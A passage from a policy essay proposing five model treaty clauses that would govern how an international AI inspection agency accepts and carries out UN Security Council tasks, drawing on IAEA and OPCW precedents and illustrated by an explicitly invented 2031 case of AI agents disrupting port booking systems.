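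A flat ban on Council tasks might fail in the first real emergency and could leave the agency with a task but no agreed terms for it. If the Council made a binding decision that an inspection must take place, the Charter would oblige the agency's members to support it on the board, whatever they had promised each other.

An AI treaty agency would do better to accept Council tasks on conditions written in advance. Powerful states could ignore the conditions, or give the work to a subsidiary organ with looser rules. But experts who can examine a training run are scarce, and an agency that already employed them would have some bargaining power. The Council needed the IAEA less in 1991, because it could borrow weapons specialists with decades of experience from governments.

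### Five model clauses

These clauses are a starting draft, one for each part of independence.

> The Agency shall begin a task for the Security Council only when two-thirds of all board members have approved a written mandate. The board shall vote within ten days of the request. Meanwhile, the Director General may require any party to preserve evidence.

A clause requiring the agency's board to vote on whether to accept a Council task would prevent a repeat of Iraq in 1991, when the IAEA's Board never voted on the task. Ten votes on a 15-seat board would be enough to accept a task, so the five permanent members could not block one by themselves.

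A two-thirds requirement would let a minority of six block a task. The IAEA Board's November 2025 resolution on Iran, which received 19 votes out of 35, would have fallen five short of that threshold. This is a real drawback, but the inspected state could easily call a task partisan if only a bare majority had approved it. A company could also delete evidence during the ten days before the vote, so the power to preserve evidence must take effect before then.

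> The Director General shall choose the sites, methods and inspectors. The Security Council or any state may propose a site and supply evidence. The Director General shall answer each proposal in writing within two days.

In Iraq, UNSCOM decided which undeclared sites the IAEA could inspect, so it could have kept the agency out of places it needed to see. Under this clause, governments could still pass on intelligence, and the Director General would have to answer in writing and so could not quietly ignore it. The inspected state could not veto individual inspectors.

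Governments will object to letting foreign inspectors enter any data centre, since the same building may hold military work or a competitor's secrets. The best reply is to restrict what inspectors may take away instead of where they may go. For example, they could analyse records on the premises and leave with only their conclusions. The access clause may still keep the United States or China from joining, and an agency without them would miss most of the systems that matter.

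> The Director General shall send each report of findings to the board and the Security Council at the same time, and publish it within fourteen days with the inspected state's reply. No state or body may change the report. The Agency shall withhold model weights, code and instructions for causing harm, and state what kind of material it has withheld.

Reporting to both bodies lets the board respond if the Council does not take up a report, as happened with Iraq in October 1997.

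Publishing findings is riskier for AI than it was for Iraq's aluminium tubes, because thieves could learn which model to steal from a report that a certain model can help design a pathogen. Withholding the technical details reduces the danger but lets the Director General hide an awkward finding. The permanent members will want to see the withheld material, and a provision in the IAEA's 1957 agreement with the UN would let them demand it. An AI agency should not copy that provision, or the coalition draft's rule that the technical body withholds nothing from the United States and China.

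> No state shall supply more than 30 per cent of a task's resources. These resources include dues, gifts, and the market value of lent staff, equipment and computing. A company's contribution shall count towards the share of the state where the company has its headquarters.

UNSCOM depended on equipment and experts that a few governments could withdraw. An AI agency might depend even more on outside suppliers, because it would need large amounts of computing power to test models, and the obvious suppliers are the companies under inspection or their rivals. The sentence on companies stops a government from using companies to get round the limit.

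The limit on each state's share of contributions could leave an urgent task without money. A reserve fund would let the agency start work while it looked for more donors. The coalition draft could not meet the limit, since two states pay for everything and one of them must supply at least half. The International Superintelligence Agency comes closer because Article III of *If Anyone Builds It* caps each party's dues, but the cap does not cover lent staff or computing.

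> **Continuation.** If a Council task ends, or states dispute whether it is in force, the Agency shall continue all work that this treaty authorises. It shall record the legal basis of each inspection and report which questions it can no longer answer.

The OPCW's own fact-finding in Syria survived the Russian vetoes of 2017, but in Iran the dispute over the snapback of UN sanctions has spread to ordinary inspections. Keeping separate records for the Council's task and for ordinary inspections would make it easier for an inspected state to reject the task and still accept the inspections, if it wanted to.

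But the clause would be useless in a state outside the treaty, where the agency would have no other right to be there. In a member state, a few routine visits could give false comfort, as the IAEA had to warn the Council about Iraq in 1999. The duty to report unanswered questions would make such warnings automatic.

The UN would not be a party to the agency's treaty, so the two organisations should repeat these terms in a relationship agreement. The OPCW's narrower agreement is a better model than the IAEA's. Whatever the agreement said, the Council could still override the terms with a decision binding on UN members, but it would have to do so openly.

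### An invented case

Everything in this case is invented, including the agency, states, companies, votes and dates. The International AI Inspectorate has a 25-member board, and its treaty contains the five clauses above.

On 3 March 2031, AI agents shut down the booking systems of ports in four countries for two days. Network records point to a data centre in Veldia run by a private company, Corvane. The model came from Halden, a developer based in State P, which is a permanent member of the Security Council. Veldia and State P are both parties to the treaty.

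State P threatens to veto the first draft of a Council resolution because it covers Halden's offices, so the sponsors limit the text to Veldia. It passes on 12 March by 11 votes to none, with State P and three others abstaining. Acting under Chapter VII, the Council decides that Veldia must preserve evidence and open any site. It requests the Inspectorate to establish within six months whether computers in Veldia ran the attack and whether copies of the model are still running there. Because the resolution covers only Veldia, the inspectors cannot use it to question the people who know the model best.

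The same day, the Director General tells Veldia to preserve its records. On 17 March the board approves the mandate by 18 votes to 3, with 4 abstentions, one more than the 17 votes it needed. The board also asks State P for Halden's training records under the treaty's ordinary reporting rules, which do not depend on the Council. State P sends a summary but not the code.

The work will cost €12 million. State Q, a rival of State P, gives €3.36 million, or 28 per cent, and offers computing time worth another €1 million. Accepting the computing time would raise State Q's share to about 34 per cent of a €13 million total, so the Inspectorate uses its reserve to rent computers elsewhere. Doing so takes four days and gives State P one less reason to say that the investigation belongs to State Q.

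Corvane does the worst damage without cheating, by routinely deleting its activity logs after 14 days. The Council's decision binds Veldia but not Corvane, and the government does not issue its own order to the company until 18 March, one day after the logs from the first day of the attack are deleted. The inspectors arrive on 24 March and find the second day's logs intact. They also visit two sites that the Director General chose from electricity records, although Corvane's lawyers keep them out of one for three days.

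On 30 April the Director General reports to the board and the Council. The remaining logs and records from network companies abroad show that the agents very likely ran in Corvane's data centre. The inspectors could not establish who had instructed the agents. They found no copies of the model running at the three sites, but could not rule out copies elsewhere. State P's ambassador asks the Director General to remove Halden's name. The report appears on 14 May with the name in it, alongside a reply from Veldia. A Director General who hoped for State P's support in the next appointment might have agreed to remove the name, and the clause on findings could not have ensured a refusal.

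In September the sponsors ask for six more months to look for copies. Twelve members vote in favour and two abstain, but State P votes against, so the task ends on 12 September.

| Invented vote | For–against–abstaining | Smallest change that would reverse the result |
|---|---|---|
| Council gives the task, 12 March | 11–0–4 | One permanent member votes no, or three supporters abstain |
| Board accepts it, 17 March | 18–3–4 | Two supporters abstain |
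| Council extends it, 12 September | 12–1–2 (vetoed) | State P abstains |

The inspectors lose their right to enter any site they choose in Veldia. They keep their regular visits to its declared data centres, and the board can still order a challenge inspection under the treaty. If Veldia had never joined the treaty, the inspectors would have had to leave the country.

The closing report of 10 October 2031 answers the Council's question about the attack but leaves open its question about copies. It also records that no inspector has seen Halden's code.
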